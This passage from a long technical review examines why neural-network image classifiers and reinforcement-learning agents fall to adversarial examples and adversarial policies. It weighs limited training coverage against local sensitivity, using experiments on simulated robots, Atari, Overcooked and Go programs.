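3. Store the altered picture with the label "cat". To a person, it is a mislabelled dog.
4. Train a new network only on such pictures, and test it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

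The new network classified the unaltered pictures with good accuracy. Under the fixed rule, a network that had learned from visible shapes would have labeled every unaltered picture of a dog as a cat. The tiny changes must therefore have carried information that also held for unaltered pictures.

This result seems to rule out the simplest coverage explanation, because a direction in which clean pictures never vary cannot by itself distinguish a clean dog from a clean cat. Shamir and colleagues answer the objection for a version with two classes, in which every picture gets the opposite label. In their model, the attack moves each cat picture down through the boundary, where it is labelled "guacamole", and each guacamole picture up through it, where it is labelled "cat". A new network trained on the moved pictures puts its boundary roughly where the first network did. An unaltered cat picture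 lies on the sheet, above that boundary, so the new network classifies it as a cat. They present this explanation as compatible with non-robust features, but it does not directly address the version with random target labels.

Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that all adversarial examples exploit useful features. They cite examples constructed by Preetum Nakkiran from which a new network cannot learn to classify clean pictures. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and treats them separately from attacks that use non-robust features. For attacks that do use those features, the coverage question is whether the training data includes enough combinations of features. The data may contain many dog shapes and many of the faint textures that indicate cats, but hardly any pictures that combine the two.

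### When the training distribution is known exactly

Artificial datasets avoid the difficulty of locating the manifold. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to classify points by which of two concentric spheres they lay on. The spheres were in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the training points were drawn uniformly from both surfaces. A network trained on 50 million points made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. Yet a search restricted to the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from randomly chosen points, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

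Adversarial examples can therefore lie on the manifold. But in 500 dimensions, most of the surface is far from any training example, even with 50 million points distributed evenly over it.

The team also proved that, because of the dataset's geometry, most points must be close to an error unless errors are extremely rare. In n dimensions, the average distance to an error can be at most approximately z/√n, where z is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which the upper tail of a bell curve equals the error rate. An error rate of 1% gives z = 2.33, so in 500 dimensions the average distance is at most about 0.10. Doubling that limit requires an error rate of about one in 600,000. The bound applies to any classifier, however it was trained, so on this dataset a small ordinary error rate is enough to produce nearby adversarial examples.

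More data could help when a network's form suited the task. A simpler network of this kind, trained on one million points, made no mistakes on 20 million test points, but adversarial examples remained. With an unlimited supply of new training points, it learned a perfect solution. But coverage was not the only influence. When training started from a perfect solution, adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps, because training reduced the average loss while making the worst case worse.

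In *Small in-distribution changes in 3D perspective and lighting fool both CNNs and Transformers*, Madan, Sasaki and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on about half a million computer-generated images, with camera positions and lighting drawn evenly from a permitted range. They then searched for small camera changes within that range that caused errors. For over 70% of correctly classified images, the search found a nearby view that the classifier got wrong.

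*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) reports far fewer on-manifold errors in a task with much more data. The classifier had to decide whether a curve in a 60 × 60 picture crosses itself. A program drew the curves and computed the correct answers, so the researchers could generate 66 million training pictures and check whether an attack had changed the true label. The table shows results for the strongest on-manifold attack and for a pixel attack that is very hard to see.

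| Training pictures | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 98.75% |
| Clean | Along the manifold | 94.8% |
| Clean | On the pixels | 12.86% |
| With random noise added | On the pixels | 92.84% |

Training on the 66 million clean pictures gave almost no protection against the pixel attack, because none of them had altered pixels. Adding random noise to the training pictures removed most of the vulnerability. Most of the remaining errors were on hard pictures, where moving the curve slightly would change the correct answer.

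Training with random noise of the same size as the attack did little to protect Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifier, probably because so little of the noise pointed in the direction an attacker would choose. Kindermans and Staats used noise with a total length of about 4.8, 32 times the attack's length of 0.15. Its typical size in any single direction was 0.08, about half the attack's length, so their training pictures did include changes comparable to the attack.

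This supports the coverage explanation but does not separate it from the sensitivity explanation, because training on noisy copies, like adversarial training, also makes the classifier less sensitive around each picture. The method also gets harder with larger pictures. At 120 × 120 pixels, the noise-trained classifier was 88.52% accurate under an attack of the same strength per pixel.

### How far more data helps

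Sensitivity depends on how close an input is to the training data. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, moved an input along a loop through several training images and measured how steeply the network's outputs changed. The outputs changed much less steeply near the training images than between them, as the coverage explanation predicts. But adversarial examples lie very close to natural images, where even the reduced sensitivity is enough for an attacker to exploit.

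More data has raised robust accuracy, the share of pictures that a classifier still gets right under attack, mainly when combined with adversarial training. Recent gains on CIFAR-10 have relied heavily on synthetic pictures. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, used pictures from an image generator and reached 70.69% against changes of up to 8/255 of the pixel range, nearly five percentage points above the previous best. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, raised this to about 74%. They studied how robust accuracy depended on model size, the amount of data and the quality of the synthetic pictures, and projected that it would level off near 90%. They estimated that people would also score about 90%, because some attacks alter a picture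 so much that its original label no longer fits.

These gains show that learning to resist attacks takes a lot of data. But the training also included attacked versions of the pictures, so the gains do not show that a shortage of clean pictures caused the vulnerability.

The kind of altered picture used in training also matters. Xiao and colleagues trained one ImageNet classifier on pixel attacks and another on approximate on-manifold attacks, which they made with an image generator. The first kept 38.88% accuracy under pixel attacks but only 7.23% under the generator's attacks. The second kept 0.03% under pixel attacks and 27.53% under the generator's attacks. The two kinds of attack are not equally strong, because the generator can change a picture considerably. Still, each kind of training helped mostly against its own kind of attack, so protection against off-manifold attacks does not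 automatically extend to on-manifold attacks, or vice versa.

### Features that share neurons

Two recent accounts attribute part of the vulnerability to how networks store information. A network may need to represent far more features than a layer has neurons. It can do this by giving each feature a direction in the space of neuron activity and letting the directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. The overlaps usually do little harm because few features are active in any natural picture.

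An attacker can make them add up. Suppose the direction for "cat" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 unrelated features, and a change to the picture raises each of those by 0.2. The apparent cat signal rises by

50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.0

which is as much as a full-strength cat feature would contribute.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea in small networks that had to store up to 100 features in 20 hidden units. Making the features rarer led the networks to store more of them, and networks that stored more were generally more vulnerable. Adversarial training reduced both the number of features stored and the vulnerability. Their evidence from ResNet18, a standard image classifier, is less direct, because they could not change superposition directly in that network and see whether its vulnerability changed too. Instead, they analysed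 its activity with sparse autoencoders, which break it into separate features. Activity in adversarially trained versions was easier to reconstruct this way, which suggests less superposition. An attack on the ordinary network increased the average number of active features in its last stage from 126 to 351.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) used an artificial task in which a network received some evidence for each of several classes and had to identify the class with the most. When the network had fewer hidden units than classes, attacks succeeded, and they closely matched the changes predicted from the overlaps between the classes' representations. In a control with one hidden unit per class, 1,000 attempts at each tested attack size produced no adversarial examples. Adding hidden units was therefore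 enough to prevent these attacks in this task, without any training on attacked inputs.

The team then trained image classifiers with a narrow layer before the output. When this layer represented CIFAR-10's ten classes with only two numbers, the overlaps between classes strongly predicted how an attack would affect the scores of classes other than its source and target, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten numbers, the correlation fell to 0.16, but some attacks still succeeded. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability but not necessary for it.

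This account also connects the two explanations. The attacks will generally leave the manifold because they activate features in combinations that natural pictures never produce. Training did not cover those combinations, but they cause errors because the network stores its features in overlapping directions.

The superposition account and the untrained-weights theorem differ on weight decay, a training technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In Melamed and colleagues' analysis, weight decay helps because it removes the leftover random weights. If each step removes one part in 10,000, less than 1% of an untrained weight remains after 50,000 steps. Stevinson and colleagues found that stronger weight decay reduced a classifier's internal representation from about 29 effective dimensions to 6, while the correlation between the overlaps and the structure of successful attacks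 rose from 0.14 to 0.79. That correlation does not measure how easy the classifier is to attack, so the two findings can both be true. Weight decay may remove one source of sensitivity while strengthening another.

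## Do adversarial opponents win only because they are unfamiliar?

The blocker that Gleave and colleagues trained beat a running robot in 86% of games while lying on the ground. The simplest explanation, that the runner had never met an opponent that behaved like this, cannot be the whole one, because other strange opponents did the runner hardly any harm. Still, in several later experiments, agents failed much less often once their training included a wider range of situations.

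### The attack on simulated robots

The victims were simulated robots that Trapit Bansal and colleagues at OpenAI had trained in pairs by self-play, with each robot facing randomly chosen old versions of its opponent. The runner and the blocker play You Shall Not Pass. In Kick and Defend, a kicker takes a penalty against a goalkeeper. In Sumo Humans, two humanoid robots wrestle, and in Sumo Ants, two four-legged robots do. Each robot observes the position, velocity and contact forces of its own joints, and the position of its opponent's joints.

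Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary with an ordinary reinforcement-learning method. The adversary could see the victim's actions but not its weights, and it received a reward only at the end of each game. The victims had trained for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps, while the adversaries trained for 20 million, less than 3% as many.

The adversarial goalkeeper never stood up either. In Sumo Humans a robot loses if it falls, so the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. The adversary won 62% and 45% of games against the other two victims, less often than normal opponents did.

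The team tested whether the adversarial blocker was physically obstructing the runner by replacing the blocker's position in the runner's input with a fixed, typical starting position. They changed nothing else.

| Opponent | Wins when the runner sees it | Wins when the runner cannot see it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial blocker | 86% | 1% |

The runner needs to see a normal blocker, but it loses to the adversarial one because it sees it. Safe RL Team's *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, an independent re-implementation, reproduced this in You Shall Not Pass, where the adversary won about 70% of games against the normal runner and about 1% against the blinded one. In the other games, hiding the opponent did not reliably protect the victim. The input in those games gives the opponent's position relative to the victim. Hiding the opponent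 holds these numbers fixed, so the opponent seems to move along with the victim, which can itself be a strange input.

Masking the opponent does not separate the two explanations. The runner sees a constant, familiar position, so it no longer sees postures that training missed or slight movements it might overreact to.

Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, concludes that the observations that defeat these victims lie on the manifold of natural data, meaning that the simulator's physics can produce them. Such an attack can still exploit a gap in training coverage. A blocker that learns to stand and obstruct has little reason to lie on the ground in a contorted position, so the victims may never have encountered this behavior in training.

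### Strange opponents that do not try to win

Gleave and colleagues tested unfamiliarity directly with two more opponents, one that moved at random and one that exerted no force. Both won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and Sumo. The result in You Shall Not Pass is especially informative because a blocker that exerts no force also collapses, and a collapsed blocker usually wins only if it lies on the ground in the right way. The team concluded that most of the victims cope well with unfamiliar observations that are not optimised to harm them.

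In Kick and Defend, the random and motionless goalkeepers won 30% to 50% of games, but probably less because they were unfamiliar than because the kickers miss many penalties whoever is in goal. All three of the Safe RL Team's kickers won more often against the random and motionless goalkeepers than against any trained one, yet they still failed to win 32% to 59% of those games.

The team also recorded the activations of a victim's network over 20,000 time steps against one normal opponent, fitted a statistical model to them, and used it to calculate how probable the activations produced by other opponents were. The adversary's were the least probable, but the random opponent's were only slightly more probable. If unusual activations were enough to make a victim fail, the random opponent should have won often too. In Sumo Humans, even other normal opponents produced activations as improbable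 as the random opponent's.

However, the statistical model describes only play against one fully trained opponent, not the victim's whole training. Self-play starts with robots that can barely move, so the victims may have met many flailing opponents early on. If so, a random opponent was less unfamiliar than the activations suggest, and beating it is weaker evidence that the victims can handle unfamiliar opponents.

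These controls show that novelty alone is not enough to cause failure, but there could still be a gap in training coverage that only a directed search reaches. Suppose, for simplicity, that each of the 24 numbers describing a humanoid opponent's joints is either high or low, and that the runner falls whenever ten particular numbers have one particular combination of values. The other 14 can take any values, so the dangerous region contains 2^14, or 16,384, postures. An opponent choosing postures at random would enter it on average once in 2^10, or 1,024, tries, and would usually leave again at once. An adversary can find the region and stay there. The random opponent's failure to win is equally consistent with local sensitivity, in which case the dangerous postures would be scattered, each with harmless neighbours.

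*When Actions Disappear* (2026) compares directed and random interference more exactly. In its experiments, an adversary removes some of the actions available to an agent trained by self-play. The victim's average reward was −2.32 when a trained adversary chose the states in which to do this, and −1.03 when the same number of states was chosen at random. Losing an action is not the same as facing an unfamiliar opponent, but the comparison shows that the choice of states matters a great deal even when the amount of interference stays the same.

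Random behaviour is a poorer control in cooperative games. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that making a single team member act at random can greatly raise the team's failure rate. This can happen even if the other members are not confused, because the team has lost a useful member. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) addresses the problem by requiring the adversarial partner to remain rational, which stops it from simply sabotaging the task. Such a partner still reduced one fixed agent's score to 4.6, compared with 240 in self-play.

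### Retraining the runner

Gleave and colleagues next trained the runner for another 20 million steps against the adversarial blocker, whose win rate fell to around 10%. A runner trained only against the adversary in this phase lost its ability to play against the normal blocker. A runner trained against both kept most of that ability, although the normal blocker's win rate rose from just under half to 57%.

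They then trained new adversaries against the retrained runners. These won at least as often as the first adversary had, but they did it by lying on the ground and tripping the runner, whereas the first had made it fall without touching it. The team took this as a sign that retraining does protect against attacks that merely confuse the victim. That reading is reasonable, because a new search should easily have found another weakness of the first kind if the runner had many of them. However, the evidence comes from only a few adversaries in one game.

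Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, built a stronger attack in the same four games by training a second network to predict the victim's moves. Victims retrained against the resulting adversaries also became more resistant to adversaries produced by other algorithms. This too suggests that retraining can protect victims against more than the behaviour it includes.

### A robot that froze

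*Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lim and Soh, 2022) varied the victim's original training. In the simulation, a robot has to move two boxes to a cart while a simulated human walks nearby. A road separates the robot from the human and neither may cross it, so the human can influence the robot only by being seen. The robot earns 1 point for picking up a box and 2 for putting it on the cart, and loses 0.005 points per time step. The episode ends after 500 steps if the robot has not finished.

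They trained five robots beside a human who chose every action at random. They then trained three adversarial humans against each robot, rewarding them for lowering its score. Every robot and every adversary trained for 800,000 steps. Beside the random human, all five robots came close to the maximum of 6 points. Beside an adversary, the average score fell by up to 126%, which is possible because a robot that achieves nothing ends up below zero. Usually the human loitered in a small area near the edge of the map and the robot stopped moving. A robot that delivers one box and then freezes scores

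3 − 500 × 0.005 = 0.5

The human's position has no bearing on the task, so the robot should have ignored it. But a human who picks a new action at every step rarely gets far from the starting point, so Lim and Soh trained a second set of robots beside a human who kept going in one direction for 5 to 15 steps before choosing another. These robots typically needed about 86 steps to finish. In that time, on open ground, the human who picked a new action at every step would end up about 8 steps from the start, and the human who kept going in one direction for longer would end up about 31 steps away.

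The second set of robots averaged between 5.27 and 5.60 points in each of the 75 pairings with the 15 adversaries. How much this proves depends on whether Lim and Soh trained new adversaries against these robots. They do not say that they did, and the adversaries in these results have the same labels as those trained against the first robots, so they are probably the same adversaries.

The second set of robots resisted all the old adversaries, so a human loitering at the edge no longer made the robot freeze. This result is informative because the old adversaries could harm robots they had not trained against. One of them cut the score of a different robot from the first set by 6.05 points. But Gleave and colleagues' retrained runner also resisted its old adversary and then lost to a new one. Without a new search for adversaries, nobody knows whether the second set had other weaknesses.

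Lim and Soh suggest that the second set of robots learned to respond correctly because their training covered more of the possible observations, but they leave testing this to future work. The first-layer weights on the human's position did not shrink to zero in either set, so wider training did not work by disconnecting this irrelevant input, although later layers might have cancelled it out. Wider coverage could also have helped by reducing sensitivity, since a robot that has seen the human everywhere may react less to where the human is.

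*Learning Vision-based Pursuit-Evasion Robot Policies* (2023) describes a similar benefit for robots that chase others. Pursuers trained against very varied evaders adapted better to unfamiliar evader behaviour than more specialised pursuers did.

### Does the number of observed dimensions matter?

Gleave and colleagues also suggested that a victim is easier to attack when the adversary controls more of the numbers the victim observes. In Sumo, the opponent's joints supply 24 of these numbers if it is a humanoid and 15 if it is a four-legged ant. The adversaries won much less often in the ant version, and the Safe RL Team also failed to beat the ants with adversarial attacks. However, a four-legged robot is harder to topple than a two-legged one, so the ant's stability may matter more than the number of inputs.

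Lim and Soh designed their experiment partly to test whether the attack needs high-dimensional observations to work. Their robots observed about a dozen numbers, only two of which gave the human's position, and the attack still worked.

When an input has few dimensions, it is also less plausible that sensitivity comes from many tiny effects adding up. In the linear model of the panda attack, aligned changes to n inputs move the output √n times as far as random ones. That factor is 388 for an ImageNet picture, 4.9 for the humanoid's joints, 3.9 for the ant's, and 1.4 for the human's position in Lim and Soh's simulation. A network might still react sharply to one of these inputs, but probably for another reason.

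More dimensions also make it harder for training to cover everything. The Safe RL Team explains the difference between humanoids and ants by arguing that more joints allow more combinations, so training leaves more of them unvisited. Even clear evidence that attacks get easier as dimensions increase would therefore fit both explanations.

### Failing without an adversary

Limited coverage is a more plausible cause of adversarial failures if agents also fail in unfamiliar situations that weren't chosen to harm them. Witty and colleagues divide the states of a game into those an agent's own policy reaches, those that only a different policy would reach, and those that no policy can reach from the usual start. In Amidar, they created unreachable states by moving the player's starting point or filling in up to four line segments. The trained agent often froze although it had the skills to carry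 on, as Lim and Soh's robots did. Sometimes it stood still until the game ended, without tracing a single line. It also overestimated how much reward it would get.

The Amidar agent did worst in states whose activations lay far from those of its training states. In Gleave and colleagues' games, by contrast, a random opponent produced very unusual activations in the victim but rarely won. The difference may come from the tasks, since an Amidar agent cannot play well without knowing which lines are left to cover, whereas a runner can ignore a blocker that is only flailing.

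Agents cannot explore their way to states that the training environment never produces. *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) makes this point about new combinations of familiar objects. The agents it examines gave these states about the same value as familiar ones, which made their value estimates unreliable.

Agents can also fail in states they could easily have reached. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, use a maze in which the agent sees a green or purple signal only at the start and has to reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. It can see its location at every step. A trained agent takes the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one. From then on it can choose the goal from its location alone, so it can forget the signal. When the researchers added ice that pushes the agent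 from one path to the other, its average reward dropped.

Signal and path can combine in four ways, but the agent produces only two of them once its behaviour has settled. A rule that follows the signal and a rule that follows the location agree on those two and disagree on the others. Suau and colleagues call this policy confounding, because the agent's own policy creates the misleading correlation. Early in training, the agent tries actions more freely and can meet all four combinations, but two disappear from its experience as it improves. A situation can therefore occur in training and still be poorly covered by the end.

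*Explore-Go* (2024) argues that training on more of the reachable states makes an agent less likely to rely on such correlations, even in states it cannot reach during training. The learning rule also matters. *Breaking Habits* (2025) finds that agents perform better outside their usual paths if they learn from each action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the agent's average choice in that state.

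Racing drones can learn similar habits. Green, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, trained a drone on one track and then added a gate on the path it already flew. The drone did not need to change course, but it lost control and crashed after passing through the new gate. Another drone turned the wrong way at the first gate of an unfamiliar track because its training track had required that turn. A policy trained on many computer-generated tracks completed 69.8% of unseen tracks, while policies trained on one track completed none. The kind of variety also mattered, since placing gates at random, instead of along smooth curves that a drone could fly, halved a score that combined success and speed.

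The evidence favours limited training coverage as the explanation for the crash, because nobody had searched for a harmful change and more varied training helped. As with the Amidar agent, the crash could also be called oversensitivity. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) reports a comparable contrast in robot arms. An arm trained on demonstrations continued its planned movement after an object shifted, whereas one trained by trial and error, over a wider range of positions, learned to recover.

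### Unfamiliar partners or unfamiliar situations?

A new opponent or partner behaves differently from the old one and creates different situations. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) separated these two differences in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. Agents trained in pairs often do badly with a partner from a separate training run.

The team let separately trained agents play together, saved every tenth state, and started new training games from the saved states. Each agent still trained only with its own partner, for the same total number of steps as before. The table gives average scores in the three kitchens where agents had serious trouble playing with unfamiliar partners.

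| Kitchen | Training | With own partner | With strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced Coordination | Ordinary | 199 | 138 |
| Forced Coordination | Added starting states | 200 | 193 |
| Coordination Ring | Ordinary | 214 | 96 |
| Coordination Ring | Added starting states | 269 | 198 |
| Counter Circuit | Ordinary | 163 | 59 |
| Counter Circuit | Added starting states | 184 | 140 |

No agent had practised with a stranger, so the gains came from practising in the situations that strangers create. This is a cleaner test of coverage than Lim and Soh's, because the partner's behaviour in training did not have to change. It has a similar limit, though, because the saved states came from games among the same group of agents that later played each other in the test, and none of the partners was trying to cause a failure. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025)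 also found that agents could learn to coordinate better with new partners without meeting any in training, by practising many tasks with the same partner.

Gessler and colleagues then designed six kitchens in which some cooks cannot see the recipe and must learn it from their partner. Training from more starting states was not enough there, and average scores with strangers stayed below zero in four of the six. Each pair had invented its own signals, such as putting an ingredient on a particular counter, and cooks could not interpret a stranger's signals because they had practiced the added situations only with their own partner.

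## Do game and control agents also fail when their input barely changes?

Perturbation attacks work on game-playing agents and simulated robots, as they do on image classifiers. At each time step, the attack usually changes each number the agent observes by no more than a fixed amount.

### Changes too small to see

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, attacked agents that played four Atari games, including Pong and Space Invaders. Each agent received the last four screens as 84 × 84 greyscale images, with pixel brightness from 0 to 1. They used Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step method to make the agent's preferred action less likely. Changing each pixel by 0.001 often cut the score by half or more. That change is about a quarter of the smallest brightness step in an 8-bit image, so the altered and original screens would be identical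 if saved as ordinary image files.

The four screens contain 28,224 numbers. In the linear model of the panda attack, aligned changes to that many inputs move the output 168 times as far as random ones. Changes designed for one agent also harmed agents that had learned the same game with a different algorithm, though less severely. Leftover random weights differ from one network to the next, so they can't be the whole explanation.

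Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, found that random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel made little difference to an agent playing Pong, while adversarial changes of 0.001 were effective. Attacking about 120 frames per game, chosen because the agent predicted high future reward in them, did far more damage than attacking every tenth frame, or about 125 per game.

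*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) introduced a stronger attack. A program trained by reinforcement learning chooses which action to push the victim towards, and a separate calculation finds a small input change that does this. The attack can therefore aim for the mistakes that will hurt the victim most later in the game. Some papers, such as *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), call learned attackers like this "adversarial policies" even when the attackers edit the victim's input. The table gives average scores from *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* for ordinary agents under random noise and under the learned attack, with both limited to the same size.

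| Task | Largest change per input | No attack | Random noise | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | 21 | −21 |
| RoadRunner (Atari) | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 44,725 | 0 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 160 |
| Ant (four-legged robot) | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | −2,580 |

In Pong, the best possible score is 21 and the worst is −21. Random noise of size 0.0002 did no harm, even though training did not cover it. Limited coverage alone therefore doesn't seem to explain why adversarial patterns of the same size, which ordinary play doesn't produce either, did.

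Random noise reduced Hopper's score by a third and Ant's by only 7%. Hopper observes 11 numbers and Ant 111, so in the linear model, aligned changes to the input change the output 3.3 times as much as random ones for Hopper and 10.5 times as much for Ant. The scores are consistent with the model but don't confirm it, because the noise levels differed and the robots differ in other ways.

An attacker can also change a very small part of the input by a larger amount. In *Minimalistic Attacks*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019) substantially lowered the scores of all four agents they tested on Breakout by altering 0.01% of the input.

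### Training agents to ignore the changes

A simple version of adversarial training failed badly on Hopper, a robot control task. When Zhang and colleagues attacked the agent during half of its training steps, it barely learned the task and scored 174 even without an attack, compared with 3,168 after ordinary training.

The paper's method follows from its bound on the value lost under attack. During training, it penalises the agent if a small change in its input would change its action. The penalty adds no new situations to the training data, so its success is evidence that sensitivity caused many of the failures. In Pong, an ordinary agent scored −21 under attack and an agent trained with the penalty scored 21. For a simulated humanoid, one version of the penalty raised the score under the strongest attack from 884 to 6,074, and the score without an attack from 5,271 to 6,624.

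Stronger attacks later reduced these gains. For the two-legged robot Walker2d, an agent trained with the penalty scored 4,487 without an attack and 2,076 under the strongest attack Zhang and colleagues tried. The learned attack of 2021 lowered the agent's score to 1,042.

*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) tested six training methods, including a new one it introduces, against 2,328 learned attackers per agent. Earlier studies had typically used between 30 and about 200. The attacker training settings that worked best against one defence were mostly not the best against another, so an agent can look robust because nobody tried the right attacker.

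In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the same researchers combined existing methods and developed a version of the penalty whose weight adjusts automatically during training. The table shows scores without an attack, then scores under the most damaging attacker. HalfCheetah is a simulated running robot.

| Training method | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
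|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise changes in action | 6,129 → 401 | 4,903 → 3,796 | 3,555 → 1,129 |
| Favour actions with a good worst case | 6,403 → 185 | 5,666 → −89 | 3,317 → 596 |
| Both | 4,800 → 4,444 | 4,786 → 4,397 | 3,147 → 1,151 |
| Self-adjusting penalty | 5,763 → 3,866 | 4,983 → 4,802 | 2,276 → 1,074 |

Combining the first two methods preserved over 90% of the score on Walker2d and HalfCheetah, but only 37% on Hopper. The highest Hopper score under attack in either paper was 1,569, from an agent that scored 2,600 when not attacked. These figures may be optimistic, because the team chose which agents to report partly by how well the agents did against these same attackers. The agents were also small, with two layers of 64 neurons. The second paper also corrects the constant α in Zhang and colleagues' bound from 182 to 200, for a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1.

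Adversarial training works in some settings. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) shows one attacked episode in which four ordinary agents reached one of their four goals, while adversarially trained agents reached all four.

Cleaning up the input just before the agent sees it has been less reliable. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) tested 192 combinations of attack and defence on a lunar-landing game and a driving simulator. Some common defences did more harm than the attacks, although averaging the last few observations worked well. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) attacked agents that learn to predict how their surroundings will change and use those predictions to improve their behaviour. Across 20 control tasks, cleaning up the input restored little of the lost performance when the attacker took the defence into account. Attacks early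 in an episode were especially harmful.

### New weak spots in place of old ones

Agents trained to resist some perturbations can become sensitive to others. Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, compared ordinary Atari agents with agents trained using Zhang and colleagues' penalty. Korkmaz looked for the smallest input change that would alter each agent's action, and found some within the limit of 1/255 per pixel that the penalty was supposed to guard against. The changes that worked on the ordinary agents had more fine detail, while those that worked on the penalised agents had more broad, smooth variations in brightness.

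Korkmaz also blacked out one pixel at a time and recorded how much worse the agent's new action was than its original one, using the agent's own estimates for the unaltered image. To measure how widely the sensitivity was spread across pixels, Korkmaz divided the sum of these losses by the square root of the sum of their squares. If k pixels matter equally and the rest don't matter at all, this ratio is √k. In Pong it was 49.8 for the ordinary agent and 1.95 for the penalised one, equivalent to about 2,480 and 4 equally important pixels. The ratio shows that sensitivity was more concentrated in the penalised agent, but not whether its total sensitivity was higher or lower.

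In RoadRunner, the ordinary agent was most sensitive to pixels in a part of the screen the player cannot reach. Leftover weights could explain this if those pixels hardly varied during training, though Korkmaz did not test that. The penalised agent was sensitive to a column of pixels elsewhere. In BankHeist, the two agents were sensitive to similar areas, including the fuel gauge. Some sensitivity to the gauge is reasonable, because the player loses a life when the fuel runs out.

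Kos and Song saw a hint of the same problem in 2017. Retraining on noise or on attacked screens made their Pong agent more resistant, even to changes larger than those used in the retraining. But when they mapped the agent's choices for many altered versions of one frame, the regions for different actions looked more fragmented than before retraining. A map of one frame is weak evidence, but it shows that an agent can score better under attack without its function becoming smoother.

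### Meaningless stones on a Go board

*Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (Lan, Zhang et al., 2022) tested KataGo and three other Go programs for local sensitivity. KataGo is a particularly useful test case because it also loses to the adversarial policy that captures ring-shaped groups.

A single stone can decide a game of Go, so the team first had to define a harmless change. They took positions from recorded games and added either one stone or one stone of each colour. When they added only one stone, they also added a pass so that the same player was still to move. They then used a stronger player, KataGo with 800 visits per move, as an "examiner" to judge whether the added stones mattered.

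A stone counted as meaningless if it lay in territory that already clearly belonged to one side and playing it changed the examiner's estimate of the winning chances by no more than 10 percentage points compared with passing. The examiner's estimate for the altered board also had to stay within 10 points of its estimate for the original. Because the same stones might fool the examiner, the team made it consider the move that had been best on the original board.

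They counted two kinds of failure:

- **Misjudging the winner.** The program's estimate of its winning chances was within 15 points of the examiner's on the original board, but at least 50 points off on the altered one.
- **Choosing a losing move.** The program's move on the original board cost at most 15 points, but its move on the altered board cost at least 50. The original move also had to remain good on the altered board, and the new move had to be bad on the original board.

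The extra conditions on the moves rule out cases where the added stones changed the right answer. In one example, Black could kill a large white group. With two stones added elsewhere, KataGo, playing Black with 50 visits, saved four of its own stones instead of killing the group.

An attack on a game succeeded if the search found at least one such board among the altered boards, which numbered about 600,000 for an average game. When the attack could add up to two stones and the programs used no tree search, KataGo misjudged the winner in all 99 games and chose a losing move in 92% of them. The other three programs failed in at least 96% of games on both measures. When the team required an error of 70 points instead of 50, the success rates ranged from 82% to 100%.

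They tested the effect of tree search on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero, an earlier Go program, had played against itself.

| KataGo's visits per move | Misjudged winner, up to two stones | Losing move, up to two stones | Losing move, one stone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 84% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| 25 | 89% | 100% | 79% |
| 50 | 58% | 68% | 21% |

According to the paper's abstract, KataGo with 50 visits plays a losing move in 58% of games. The detailed results, which cover only 19 games, show that it misjudges the winner in 11 (58%) and plays a losing move in 13 (68%).

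Search helped at 50 visits but not at only a few. This would be expected if the errors are confined to isolated positions, because search also evaluates later positions, where the network may be right again. By contrast, the ring exploit still wins most games when KataGo uses 10 million visits. Lan and colleagues did not measure success rates above 50 visits, so we can't tell from their results how many of these failures would remain at 4,096 visits, where play is clearly superhuman.

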